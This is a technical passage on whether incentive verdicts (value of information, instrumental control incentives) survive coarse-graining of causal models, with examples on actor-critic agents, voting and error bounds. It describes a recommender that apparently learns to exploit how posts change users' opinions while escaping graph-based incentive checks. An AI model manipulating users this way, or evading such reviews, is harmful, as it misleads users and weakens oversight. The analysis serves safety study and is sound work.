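The proof uses two actions and two states. The map leaves the action, state and reward unchanged and drops the critic's predictions and both original utilities. If someone changes how actions affect the state, or how the state affects the reward, the critic in the fine model works out the new expected reward of each action, and the actor picks the action with the higher prediction. In the coarse model, the agent compares the same two expected rewards directly. Both models break ties the same way, so they always select the same action. Interventions that set the policy itself also have matching effects.

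A mechanised abstraction compares only probabilities, which is not generally enough to preserve an instrumental control incentive (ICI). It is enough here because the coarse graph is the chain A → S → R with independent background factors. No variable affects the reward both through the state and by another route, so the probabilities under interventions determine whether there is an ICI on the state.

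The merger creates this ICI if the merged agent is compared with the actor alone, which has no ICI on the state in the fine model. If it is compared with the actor and critic together, we can't yet say whether the merger creates the ICI, because there is no definition of an ICI for several agents. The earlier result on when ICIs carry over doesn't help, because it assumes that utility stays the same. Here the utility changes from predicted reward to actual reward, although the arrows from action to state to reward are the same in both models.

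The coarse model is valid only if nobody tampers with the critic. If someone fixes the critic's predictions at (1, 0), the actor takes action 0 and earns 0.26 on average, while the coarse model still predicts action 1 and an average of 0.66. The test for a mechanised abstraction does not cover this intervention, because the coarse model omits the critic and ω assigns the intervention no counterpart.

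The critic must also correctly predict the expected reward of actions the actor doesn't take. Suppose the actor always takes action 0, and the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for it but wrongly predicts 0 for action 1. The actor has no incentive to switch, and the critic has no incentive to correct its prediction, since its score depends only on the action taken. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a single agent maximising reward would take action 1. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid the problem by specifying a critic that correctly predicts the expected reward of every action. In a system that has explored too little, the coarse diagram could overstate how well the two parts pursue reward together.

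### Ruling out agents at the coarse level

A reviewer may also want assurance that merging variables won't create an agent where the fine model has none. Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable an agent if its mechanism always responds rationally to some utility function. This condition alone is too weak, because any behaviour is optimal under a constant utility function. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

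Proposition 16 states that a coarse variable is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

- The coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction of the fine one.
- τ does not merge any values of the coarse variable's direct causes.
- The mechanisms in the variable's fine cluster never respond to other mechanisms.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Each setting has a fine counterpart, and the cluster follows the same fixed rules under both. Since τ keeps all the detail about the direct causes, the coarse variable also depends on them in the same way under both settings. If τ lost some of this detail, a fixed rule could appear to adapt. For example, suppose a device reacts to crimson but not to scarlet. If the coarse model records both as red, the device's apparent response to red changes with the mix of shades.

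As stated, however, the proposition fails when the coarse model drops an agent that acts through the cluster. Adapting an example from Kenton and colleagues gives a counterexample. A designer chooses a blueprint for a Celsius or a Fahrenheit thermometer, a workshop builds whatever the blueprint specifies, and the reading is correct if the thermometer uses the local scale. The designer always chooses the local scale. The workshop's rule never changes, so the thermometer's mechanism does not respond to anything.

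Suppose the coarse model drops the blueprint and keeps only the thermometer and whether its reading is correct. If the local scale changes, the thermometer changes too. Its mechanism in the coarse model therefore always adapts in the way that makes the reading correct, which makes the thermometer a non-trivial agent.

All the conditions of the proposition hold. The thermometer has no direct causes in the coarse graph, so τ merges none of their values. Forcing the workshop to build a Celsius thermometer, whatever the blueprint specifies, corresponds to setting the coarse mechanism to Celsius, and the same is true for Fahrenheit. The two models then give the same outcomes under every intervention that ω covers.

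The proof fails because it assumes that the cluster behaves the same way once the coarse direct causes are known. That is false here, since the dropped blueprint also affects the thermometer. The proof holds if, in addition, every outside variable with an arrow into the cluster belongs to the cluster of one of the coarse direct causes, and the fine cluster does not affect those causes.

In the thermometer example, the designer's agency moves to a different variable rather than disappearing. This fits what zac_kenton (2022), first author of the paper *Discovering Agents*, wrote in comments on a forum post of the same title. Kenton expected the presence of agency to survive coarse-graining, but not the number of agents or which variables count as decisions and utilities, and had no results on the question. Whether agency survives must at least depend on what the modeller drops, because a coarse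 model with a single variable has no other mechanism for that variable to respond to.

### Sharing a goal is not enough

The actor and critic have different utilities but can act as one agent. Agents that share a utility can also fail to act as one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ.

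A single agent making both choices would choose 1 twice. With two agents, both choosing 0 is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. The single-agent model omits this equilibrium, so it is not a mechanised abstraction. If each agent instead correctly assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1, and the single-agent model becomes a strong mechanised abstraction. Whether the pair counts as one agent therefore depends on how its members reason about each other as well as on what they want.

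Merging agents can also pool information that they don't share. In an example calculated from the definitions, a human sees a fair bit X but cannot communicate it, and a robot that cannot see X has to guess it. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The robot is right half the time, so X has a value of information (VoI) of 0.5 for the robot. If a modeller merges the two into one agent that sees X and makes the guess, that agent is always right and has nothing more to learn about X, so the robot's incentive to observe X disappears from the model.

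The test for a mechanised abstraction detects this error, because the guess matches X half the time in one model and always in the other. The conditions on influence-diagram homomorphisms also rule out the merger, since they require every decision in a merged node to have the information the merged node has.

The method of Kenton and colleagues can produce a similar error. They apply it to a game in which a human knows their own preferences and a robot has to infer them from the human's actions. The human and the robot have the same utility, and the method assigns all the decisions to one agent. They acknowledge that this is wrong and explain that the game violates one of their assumptions, which in effect rules out separate agents with a shared utility.

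### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a single agent can stand in for a large group. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much pollution q to produce, and a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where Q is the total pollution of all five countries and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The interventions reduce a for some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. In the fine model, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens under their countries' voting rules. In the coarse model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form.

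The test compared three voting rules:

- Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty the best strategy, and the country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility.
- Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote.
- Under the random-dictator rule, a lottery selects one citizen in each country, whose preferences decide.

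The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in each country's preferences, then tested it on 500 others. The baseline predicted that an intervention would change nothing. The table gives the average absolute error in pollution, summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Country model compared with baseline |
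|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result mainly tests the neural network. The citizens' utilities add up to a country utility of the assumed form, so the coarse model is exact and the remaining error comes from fitting it. The median-voting result is more informative, because a country that uses median voting is not guaranteed to maximise such a utility. The low error in that case shows that the single-agent model can still be a good approximation.

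Under random dictatorship, a lottery picks each country's dictator, and the country then behaves exactly like one agent with that dictator's preferences. But those preferences change from one draw to the next, so the country has no stable preferences that the coarse model could use for prediction. The neural network receives only the intervention as input, not the lottery's result. The lottery also contributes to the large baseline error, because it can change pollution even when citizens' preferences stay the same.

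Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. It suggests that a group can be modelled as one agent when its joint choices respond to change as if they served one stable objective, even if its members disagree. It doesn't test whether incentives carry over, because the interventions changed only one part of citizens' preferences and the researchers measured only pollution levels. To establish an ICI on an intermediate variable, such as factory output, the coarse model would also have to reproduce the effects of interventions on that variable.

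### The recommender paid by predicted clicks

Mechanism variables also reveal a problem with the redesigned recommender, which is rewarded for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. Everitt and colleagues note that it still has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on predicted clicks, and so delivers content that users want, but that its graph rules out an ICI on influenced opinions.

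Kenton and colleagues point out that this graph doesn't show where the click predictions come from. A developer would often train the click model on data from past users, who were influenced by the posts they saw. If people reacted differently to posts, the data would change, which would change the click model and then the recommender's policy. The mechanism of influenced opinions therefore affects the mechanism of predicted clicks, although the graph has no arrow between the two variables.

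For example, suppose inflammatory posts made past users angry, and they clicked on 80% of those posts but only 50% of calm ones. The click model learns these rates, so the recommender chooses inflammatory posts. If inflammatory posts had not made users angry, users would have clicked on only 40% of them, and the recommender would have chosen calm posts. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as a sign that it influences users in a goal-directed way.

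There is still no ICI on a current user's opinion under the formal definition. Resetting that opinion leaves the predicted clicks unchanged, because the click model is already fixed. But the absence of an ICI does not show that the system doesn't exploit changes in opinion.

The proposal to train the click model on users who each saw only one post was meant to prevent this. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) offered an alternative, a prediction model that assumes posts have independent effects. Kenton and colleagues accept that Everitt and colleagues probably had such a click model in mind. But the same graph describes both the intended system and the unsafe one, so the graph alone can't show which one a developer has built.

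They conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism except an agent's policy responds to another mechanism. The unsafe recommender violates this condition because the click model responds to how users' opinions change. The critic-only diagram also violates it, because it treats the actor as part of the environment even though the actor's policy responds to the critic's. The coarse actor-critic diagram meets the condition because only the agent's policy responds to other mechanisms.

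Simplifying a model can create these hidden dependencies. Kenton and colleagues show this with an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on the reward in the first. Dropping the first round turns this dependence into a direct arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy. For the recommender, the one-round graph leaves out past users and the click data they generated.

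Restoring the missing history makes the dependence visible, but not as an ICI. Let K record whether inflammatory posts make people angry, and suppose both possibilities are equally likely. K affects both current users' reactions and past clicks, which determine the click model. If the recommender observes neither K nor the click model, it does best by always choosing inflammatory posts, with an average predicted click rate of 60%. If it observes K, it chooses inflammatory posts only when they make people angry, and the average rises to 65%.

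K therefore has a VoI of 0.05, while influenced opinions still have no ICI. Even in the more detailed graph, a reviewer who checked only control incentives would miss the recommender's reliance on users' susceptibility. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend incentive analysis to models whose mechanisms depend on one another.

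## When the coarse model is only approximately right

Coarse models in science are rarely exact. Chalupka and colleagues, for example, reduced detailed maps of Pacific winds and sea temperatures to one coarse variable each. One state of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño, but the coarse model only approximated the detailed model's predictions. An analyst who infers incentives from such a model needs to know how large its errors are and whether errors of that size could change the conclusion.

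### Measuring the error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the El Niño model to introduce a relaxed version of τ-abstraction. They start with a distance d between coarse states. For each background context u and each allowed intervention i, they compare the two routes from the fine model to a coarse state:

d(τ(M_F(u, i)), M_C(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))).

The error of the coarse model is the largest of these distances over all contexts and allowed interventions, under the best choice of τ_U. An error of 0 means the coarse model is a τ-abstraction.

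The modeller chooses the distance d, and can give no weight to mistakes about variables they don't care about. To study incentives, they need a distance under which an error of α means that utility is wrong by at most α.

If the background factors have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues average the distance over contexts but still use the intervention that gives the largest distance. Another version measures the probability of a large error and ignores small ones. They also consider coarse interventions that someone could carry out in several ways. A person could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly warm it evenly. The modeller can therefore weight the fine interventions by how likely they are.

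If the fine model is slightly wrong, even an exact abstraction of it can be badly wrong about the real system, because τ can turn a small difference into a large one. In the earlier voting example, miscounting one vote out of 99 can change which side wins.

### A bound on the value of information

The next result follows from the definitions. Suppose the coarse model gets the best achievable expected utility right to within ε, both with and without the link from X to the decision:

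|V_with^F − V_with^C| ≤ ε and |V_without^F − V_without^C| ≤ ε.

Subtracting one VoI from the other gives

VoI^F − VoI^C = (V_with^F − V_with^C) − (V_without^F − V_without^C).

Each bracket lies between −ε and ε, so the two values of information differ by at most 2ε. When ε is 0, this is the earlier condition for equal VoI. The table applies this bound with ε = 0.05. VoI is never negative, so the range for the fine model doesn't go below 0.

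| VoI in the coarse model | Possible VoI in the fine model | Is positive VoI guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | yes |
| 0.08 | 0 to 0.18 | no |
| 0 | 0 to 0.10 | no |

The factor of 2 is necessary. In the earlier choice between betting on a fair bit X and playing safe, suppose a winning bet and the safe option both pay 0.86, so X has no VoI. If the coarse model records the winning payoff as 0.90 and the safe one as 0.82, each is wrong by 0.04, but X has a VoI of 0.08 in the coarse model, twice that error.

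An abstraction error gives ε only if it compares policies as well as hard interventions. An optimal policy in each model must have a counterpart in the other whose expected utility is within ε, and the same must hold among policies that ignore X. Dyer and colleagues use a bandit bound of similar form, in which the gap between two actions' expected rewards can change by up to twice the error in each.

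A modeller who knows the direction of an error can draw stronger conclusions. Merging values of X never raises its VoI, so if that is the only change, a positive VoI in the coarse model implies a positive VoI in the fine model.

An approximate version of Blackwell's theorem limits how much VoI such a merger can remove. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) reviews the central concept, Lucien Le Cam's *deficiency*. It measures how closely someone who sees only the coarse observation could imitate the fine one, using random draws if necessary. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the deficiency is δ, replacing the fine observation with the coarse one lowers VoI by at most δ.

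For example, suppose a test for an infection is correct 90% of the time, whether or not the patient is infected, and the coarse model replaces it with one that is correct 85% of the time. The deficiency is then 0.05. A doctor who earns 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, with both conditions equally likely, loses exactly that much. The bound covers every objective with payoffs between 0 and 1, so it still applies if a designer switches from one such objective to another. Payoffs need a fixed range because, as *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) points out, rescaling utility could otherwise make any loss arbitrarily large.

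In problems with many steps, ε has to refer to total utility. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) bounds the difference in total reward by L × T × ε′, where ε′ is the largest discrepancy at any one step, T is the number of steps, and L measures how sharply rewards depend on observations. The bound is useless in a standard problem where an agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, because the penalty depends on where the tiger is, and the sequence of observations does not contain that information.

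*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves that such losses can accumulate, using an example with four states and two actions. The abstraction merges two states whose best actions differ. It keeps the rewards exact, and its probabilities of moving between states are off by only a small amount η. But an agent that sees only the merged state chooses wrongly half the time, and each mistake lowers its chance of reaching a state that keeps giving rewards. The loss per episode is proportional to η times the square of the episode's length. More experience doesn't help, because the agent can never tell the two states apart.

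### Why a small average error is not enough

Researchers disagree about whether to report the worst error or an average. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, note that the first frameworks took the maximum error over interventions, while several later methods take the average. For example, Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, weight all interventions equally but let the modeller choose other weights.

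Averaging over background contexts is harmless for VoI, because expected utility is an average over contexts, but averaging over interventions is not harmless. Suppose a recommender can show any of 100 posts to two equally common types of user. Ninety-eight posts earn 0.5 from everyone. Post A earns 1 from the first type and 0 from the second, and post B does the reverse. The recommender earns 1 every time if it can see the user's type and averages 0.5 if it can't, so the VoI of type is 0.5.

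Suppose the coarse model says that A and B also earn 0.5 from everyone. It is exactly right about 98 posts and wrong by 0.5 about the other two, so its average error is 0.01. Its average error over all 10,000 deterministic policies that can respond to the user's type is also 0.01. Anyone who used 0.01 as ε would conclude that the VoI of type is at most 0.02, but the worst-case error is 0.5, which is too large to support that bound.

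The two posts that the coarse model gets wrong are the ones an informed agent would choose. If we know that a policy has weight w, its error is at most the average error divided by w. But with 100 equally weighted posts, an average error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 on any one of them. Giving more weight to the optimal policy would tighten this bound, but the modeller may not know which policy that is.

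A modeller can also look for the region where the coarse model works. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does this for causal abstractions with an input space. The usual score for these abstractions is the proportion of input pairs on which swapping internal values has the predicted effect. This score does not show where the failures are, so the method searches for sets of inputs on which the abstraction is fully faithful. For incentives, such a region would have to include the situations that optimal policies produce, both with and without the extra information.

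How the error is measured also matters. Some methods report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and two distributions of utility have a divergence of 0.005, a standard inequality guarantees only that their expected utilities differ by at most 0.05.

### How small errors flip yes-or-no verdicts

An incentive verdict depends only on whether a quantity is exactly zero, so an arbitrarily small error can reverse it. In the earlier bet with a safe payoff of 1, recording that payoff as 0.999 raises the VoI of the bit from 0 to 0.001. Similarly, including or omitting a weak arrow can change which incentives a graph admits, even if the arrow barely affects utility. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

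If the graph of an approximate coarse model rules out VoI for X, the fine model may still have VoI for X, but no more than 2ε. Positive VoI in the coarse model guarantees positive VoI in the fine model only when the coarse VoI exceeds 2ε. Whether a VoI below that limit matters depends on the system, since a gain of 0.001 clicks per post adds up to a million clicks over a billion posts.

Another short derivation shows that a strong enough instrumental control incentive (ICI) also survives small errors. Let the strength of the incentive be the gap between E_π[U_{X_d} | pa_D] and E_π[U | pa_D]. Suppose both models contain X, utility and the same observations. Suppose also that in every background context, the coarse model's values for X and utility are correct to within α, whether someone follows the policy, sets D or sets X. Finally, suppose that a change of 1 in X changes coarse utility by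 at most L.

The coarse model's value for X_d may be wrong by up to α, which shifts utility by up to Lα. Each of the two utilities may also be wrong by up to α, so the error in the gap between them is at most (2 + L)α. The two models may have different optimal policies, but any policy that is optimal in the fine model is within 2ε of the best in the coarse one. The fine model therefore has an ICI if, for every coarse policy within 2ε of the best, the gap exceeds (2 + L)α for some decision context and some alternative decision.

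A bound on the error averaged over background contexts is not enough for this argument, because an ICI is defined for one decision context at a time. If the average error is α, the error in a decision context with probability p can be as large as α/p.

### Merging values that have different effects

So far the coarse model's predictions have been definite but slightly wrong. When a modeller merges values that have different effects, it may be unclear what the coarse model should predict. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* calls the rule against such mergers the *abstract invariance condition*, and argues that modellers usually assume it and can seldom check it.

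Its insurance example violates the condition. One cheap plan leads to a successful claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Among customers who get a cheap plan, 80% get the better one at the first company and 20% at the second. As with total cholesterol, a projected abstraction treats setting the plan to "cheap" as drawing one of the cheap plans at random in the company's usual proportions, so claims succeed with probability 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

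The company now affects the claim even when the type of plan is fixed, so the coarse graph needs an arrow from company to claim, which the ordinary cluster graph lacks. The paper gives rules for adding every such arrow, and proves that an analyst can answer a coarse question from data exactly when ordinary causal methods can answer it on the enlarged graph.

An experiment with images of coloured digits shows why the arrows matter. The digit influenced the image, and the image determined a colour label, but the coarse model recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A neural network using the enlarged graph became more accurate with more data, but one using the ordinary cluster graph never learned the right answer.

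The paper also defines a coarse model as consistent for a single query, such as the probability of a successful claim under a cheap plan, if it and the fine model give the same answer to that query, even if their answers to all other queries differ. Given the full fine model, an algorithm in the paper can build a projected abstraction that is consistent for every coarse query, including counterfactual ones.

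VoI compares the best of many policies with and without an observation, so it is not a single query of this kind. But as shown earlier, the joint distribution of X, utility and the agent's other observations under each fixed decision determines it. If the coarse model keeps these variables and the decision unchanged, a projected abstraction can therefore merge the others, even lossily, without changing the VoI of X.

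The guarantee fails when the merged variable is the decision. Adding a cost to the paper's example shows this. Suppose a customer chooses the plan, earns 1 if the claim succeeds, and pays 0.4 for an expensive plan. A claim on an expensive plan succeeds with probability 0.9, so the plan is worth 0.5 on average. The two companies are equally common. In the fine model, the customer always picks the better cheap plan and earns 0.9 on average, so knowing the company has no value.

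In the coarse model, "cheap" is worth 0.74 at the first company and 0.26 at the second. A customer who knows the company chooses "cheap" at the first and "expensive" at the second, earning 0.62 on average. A customer who doesn't know the company earns 0.5 on average with either choice. The projected abstraction therefore creates a VoI of 0.12, although it answers every coarse query correctly. Those answers are correct for a customer who cannot choose between the cheap plans, which is a different decision problem.

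Control incentives on a lossy variable have a similar problem. In the earlier two-drug example, a projected abstraction would still hide the incentive on the HDL and LDL pair, because resetting total cholesterol to medium draws the split between HDL and LDL from what the chosen drug produces.

### Errors in new conditions

An error measured under one distribution of background factors may grow when that distribution changes. Felekis and colleagues look for abstraction maps that keep working after such changes. Their method, DiRoCA, finds the linear map whose error, averaged over interventions, is smallest under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the ones in the data. They prove an upper limit on this worst-case error. The limit depends on the mismatch in the original data, the size of the permitted shifts and how much the map magnifies them.

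They tested the method on simulations, battery-manufacturing data and images of coloured digits. The table compares it with an otherwise similar method that ignores possible shifts. Lower numbers are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Test | No protection against shifts | Radius set by theory | Best-performing radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery data, with added noise | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
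| Coloured digits, with added noise | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |
| Coloured digits, rotated by 30° (relative error) | 1,780.9% | 101.7% | 28.0% |
| Linear lung-cancer simulation, with errors in ω | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |

The gains on the digits are large, even against the best competing method, which scored 470.7 with noise and 276.7% with rotation. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. The battery results varied by roughly 150 either way, more than the difference between the methods. In the lung-cancer simulation, the radius set by theory did worse than no protection, and the best radius did only slightly better. Protection also slightly worsened results in the linear simulations when conditions did not change.

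None of these figures can serve as ε in the bound on VoI. They average over interventions, so a large error under the optimal policy could go unnoticed. They also combine errors in all the coarse variables instead of measuring errors in utility. A version for incentives would have to take the worst case over policies as well as over distributions.

### Finding errors by testing

An analyst who can't calculate the error directly has to estimate it from a sample of interventions. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty measures of whether a coarse model is valid. They built ten systems with known coarse explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a computer processor, and made broken versions of each model or map.

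Measures based only on observed behaviour often missed the faults. In six further experiments designed to contain subtle faults, only the researchers' own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It averages the mismatch between the two models over randomly chosen interventions, including some on variables that the coarse model drops. Without those, it missed two of the faults. Testing dropped variables is stricter than VoI requires, since it would reject the earlier model that drops a user's mood but correctly predicts the effect of every post.

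For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell valid models from broken ones almost every time. Rare faults took more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues showed this using small neural networks that ranked the items in a list, with a coarse model that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. Longer lists made the fault rarer, and the number of interventions needed rose in proportion to the list's length. In general, detecting a fault that affects a fraction p of cases takes a number of tests proportional to 1/p.

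This is a serious limitation for incentive analysis, because an optimal policy may select cases that random tests rarely reach. In the example with 100 posts, a random sample of 30, drawn with replacement, would include neither of the two misjudged posts about 55% of the time. The measured error would then be 0, although the coarse model misses a VoI of 0.5. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future work should choose interventions adaptively to find faults faster. To check incentives, such a search could concentrate on policies that score highly in either model.

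The benchmark also does little to test ICIs. All its coarse models are deterministic, and Méloux and colleagues leave to future work the case where both models have background factors that the analyst must match context by context. An ICI can depend on that matching, as the two mood models showed.

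## What a proof of independence from granularity would have to show

The claim that incentive verdicts don't depend on a model's level of detail, or granularity, can mean three things. Let F be a fine model, and let C and C′ be two coarse models of it. Let I_C(Y) be the verdict in C on its variable Y, and let I_F(S) be the verdict in F on a set S of fine variables taken as a whole. Let c(Y) be the set of fine variables that Y summarises.

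- *Fine–coarse agreement* means that I_C(Y) = I_F(c(Y)) for every coarse model C and every variable Y in it.
- *Coarse–coarse agreement* means that I_C(Y) = I_C′(Y′) whenever Y and Y′ summarise at least one fine variable in common.
- *Shared-variable agreement* means that I_C(X) = I_C′(X) whenever both coarse models keep X as a separate variable.

Fine–coarse agreement implies shared-variable agreement, because both coarse models must then give the same result for X as the fine model. The reverse is false, since two coarse models can agree and both be wrong. For example, every coarse model of the earlier bet whose only change is to leave out the safe option creates the same false VoI.

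### Correct models that disagree

Coarse–coarse agreement fails in the notification system, where interest M₁ and irritation M₂ both copy the decision D and cancel out in the utility U = M₁ − M₂ + 0.1D. The table, calculated from the definitions, compares three coarse models. In each, the best policy is to send the notification, which gives a utility of 0.1. The third column shows the utility when the agent still sends the notification but the remaining variable takes the value it would have had if the agent had not sent it.

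| Variable kept | Utility in the coarse model | Utility after reset | ICI on that variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, M₁ | M₁ − 0.9D | −0.9 | yes |
| Irritation, M₂ | 1.1D − M₂ | 1.1 | yes |
| Difference, N = M₁ − M₂ | N + 0.1D | 0.1 | no |

The model that drops M₂ treats irritation as a direct loss of utility from sending the notification. It is a τ-abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense as long as no allowed intervention sets M₂. It has an ICI on interest, while the model that keeps only N, the difference between interest and irritation, has no ICI on N.

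Stricter maps don't restore the agreement. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction forbids dropping M₂, but it accepts the difference model, and it also accepts the fine model as an abstraction of itself. The fine model has an ICI on interest, while the difference model has no ICI on N. Fine–coarse agreement still holds for both, because the fine model has no ICI on the pair of interest and irritation.

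Shared-variable agreement is a more realistic goal, but it can fail for VoI. In the earlier example with two copies of a bit, dropping the copy the agent observes gives the other copy VoI. Both models contain that other copy and differ only in what else the agent appears to know.

### What the theorem must fix

Fine–coarse agreement is therefore the natural thing to prove. The table lists what the theorem has to specify and what can go wrong if it doesn't.

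| What the theorem must fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The class of maps | An exact transformation can merge odd and even numbers when the agent is betting on parity, which erases VoI |
| Matching policies and options | Leaving out a safe option creates VoI |
| Utility that can be recovered from coarse states | Regrouping payoffs changes which action is best |
| The same information at the decision | Drawing a partly observed cluster as fully observed hides VoI |
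| Agreement on counterfactuals, for ICIs | Two models match in every experiment, but only one has an ICI |
| A rule linking a cluster to its members | Two feelings have an ICI together but not separately |
| No exact cancellation | Interest and irritation each have an ICI, but their difference has none |
| Which parts of the system are agents | One diagram of an actor-critic system rules out an ICI on the state, and another admits it |
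| Closure under repeated abstraction | Two valid simplifications combine into an invalid one |

### Which maps, and how they combine

A proof would have to specify which kind of abstraction it covers, because definitions differ in what they require. The basic definition that Schooltink and Zennaro use allows any surjective map and doesn't require causal consistency, which they measure separately. Among the stricter definitions, a theorem about constructive abstractions would not automatically cover all strong ones. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, because the fine variables don't divide into one cluster per coarse variable.

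Modellers often simplify in stages, so the class of maps should also be closed under composition. Beckers and Halpern proved that uniform transformations have this property. Their constructive abstractions do not, as a small example derived from their definitions shows. In the example, two people each vote for or against a proposal. One coarse model records the number of votes in favour, and a coarser one records only whether the two people agreed. Each step is a constructive abstraction.

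Going directly from the votes to agreement is not a valid abstraction. Fixing the first person's vote in favour leaves both agreement and disagreement possible, so the derived counterpart in the agreement model is to do nothing. But if both people would otherwise have voted against, fixing that vote turns agreement into disagreement. The problem does not appear in the two-step route because fixing one vote has no counterpart in the intermediate model, which counts votes. Later versions of constructive abstraction, including Lorenz and Tull's, avoid the problem by testing only interventions on whole clusters.

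*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) proves a theorem whose form would suit incentives well. The theorem sorts a fine model's variables into blocks and identifies which one-to-one recodings of the variables keep every constructive abstraction of the model constructive. These are exactly the recodings that recode each block separately, apart from a permitted reordering of the blocks. The proof that no other recoding works uses the abstraction that keeps every block in full, since a coarser one might discard the evidence that a recoding had mixed two blocks.

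A matching theorem for incentives would identify the largest class of maps that preserve a verdict for any choice of the model's functions. Blackwell's theorem does something similar for merged observations.

### Options and payoffs

For VoI, the coarse model needs to reproduce only the best expected utility with and without the observation. An ICI requires more, because its definition refers to every optimal policy. Suppose a recommender can show an inflammatory, useful or dull post. The inflammatory post gets a click by making the user angry, the useful post gets a click whatever the user's mood, and the dull post gets a click only if the user is already angry. Only the inflammatory post makes the user angry.

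In the detailed model, showing the useful post is optimal, and changing the user's mood would not affect the click, so anger has no instrumental control incentive (ICI). If a coarse model leaves out the useful post, the only optimal policy is to show the inflammatory one. Resetting anger would then remove the click, so anger has an ICI in the coarse model. The best expected utility is 1 in both models, so comparing these values would not reveal the error.

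The coarse model also has to preserve the payoffs. Jørgensen and colleagues, in their work on collective agency, treat utility as a function of the other variables instead of giving it a node. Their reason is that two agents might care about the same thing in opposite ways. If one wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and the other as few as possible, separate utility nodes would be linked by logic and not by cause and effect. This approach makes the requirement easy to state. If u is the fine utility function and v the coarse one, then for every fine state x,

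u(x) = a · v(τ(x)) + b, for some constants a > 0 and b.

Dropping a variable that affects utility can break this condition. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, calls a graph *value sufficient* if it includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. For example, suppose orange juice and a medicine interact to cause a nasty side effect. Someone unaware of the interaction might judge the value of drinking the juice to be independent of taking the medicine. The graph must include the side effect before it can support a judgement that the two values are independent.

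With numbers added, this example shows how an incentive can disappear. Suppose juice is worth 1, the medicine is worth 5, and the side effect of combining them is worth −10. A patient takes the medicine half the time, and an agent decides whether to serve juice. If the agent doesn't know whether the patient has taken the medicine, it should serve none. If it does know, it can serve juice only when the patient hasn't taken the medicine and gain 0.5 on average, which is the medicine's VoI. In a coarse model that deletes the side effect and its −10, serving juice is always best, so the medicine has no VoI. To drop the variable safely, the modeller must keep the −10 as a penalty for combining juice with medicine.

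Vassend's theory concerns which utility functions fit a causal graph. It shows which parts of a utility function need revising when causal assumptions change, which a modeller who adds or removes variables must also work out. The theory does not compare incentives across levels of detail.

The coarse model must preserve the agent's information as well as its payoffs. Influence-diagram homomorphisms do this by requiring that, at each decision, the agent observe either all of a cluster or none of it.

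### What counts as the same intervention

An ICI requires the two models to agree about counterfactuals, which experiments can't always settle. But even a claim about interventions depends on knowing which real actions count as interventions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with a dialogue about whether A causes B or B causes A. One speaker believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. The other makes B equal 5 and finds that the distribution of A has changed. The first replies that the action must have intervened on A as well.

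If an action counts as setting B only when A's distribution stays the same, the prediction that setting B leaves A unchanged comes true whichever variable is the cause, so no experiment could refute the model. The paper proves that any interpretation with four seemingly desirable properties is circular in this way, and describes five that avoid the circularity by giving up at least one of those properties.

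The issue is pressing for coarse variables because people can change "opinion" or "total cholesterol" in many ways. A theorem that assumes agreement under interventions is useful in practice only if someone specifies, before running the experiment, which actions count as setting the coarse variable.

### Clusters, members and coincidences

Knowing which members of a pair have an ICI is never enough to tell whether the pair has one. The table gives an example of each case, calculated from the definitions. In every example, D is 0 or 1, and M₁ and M₂ copy D.

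| Members with an ICI | A case where the pair has one | A case where the pair has none |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Utility is M₁ + M₂ | Interest and irritation cancel |
| One | Utility is M₁ | A machine's guard and blade |
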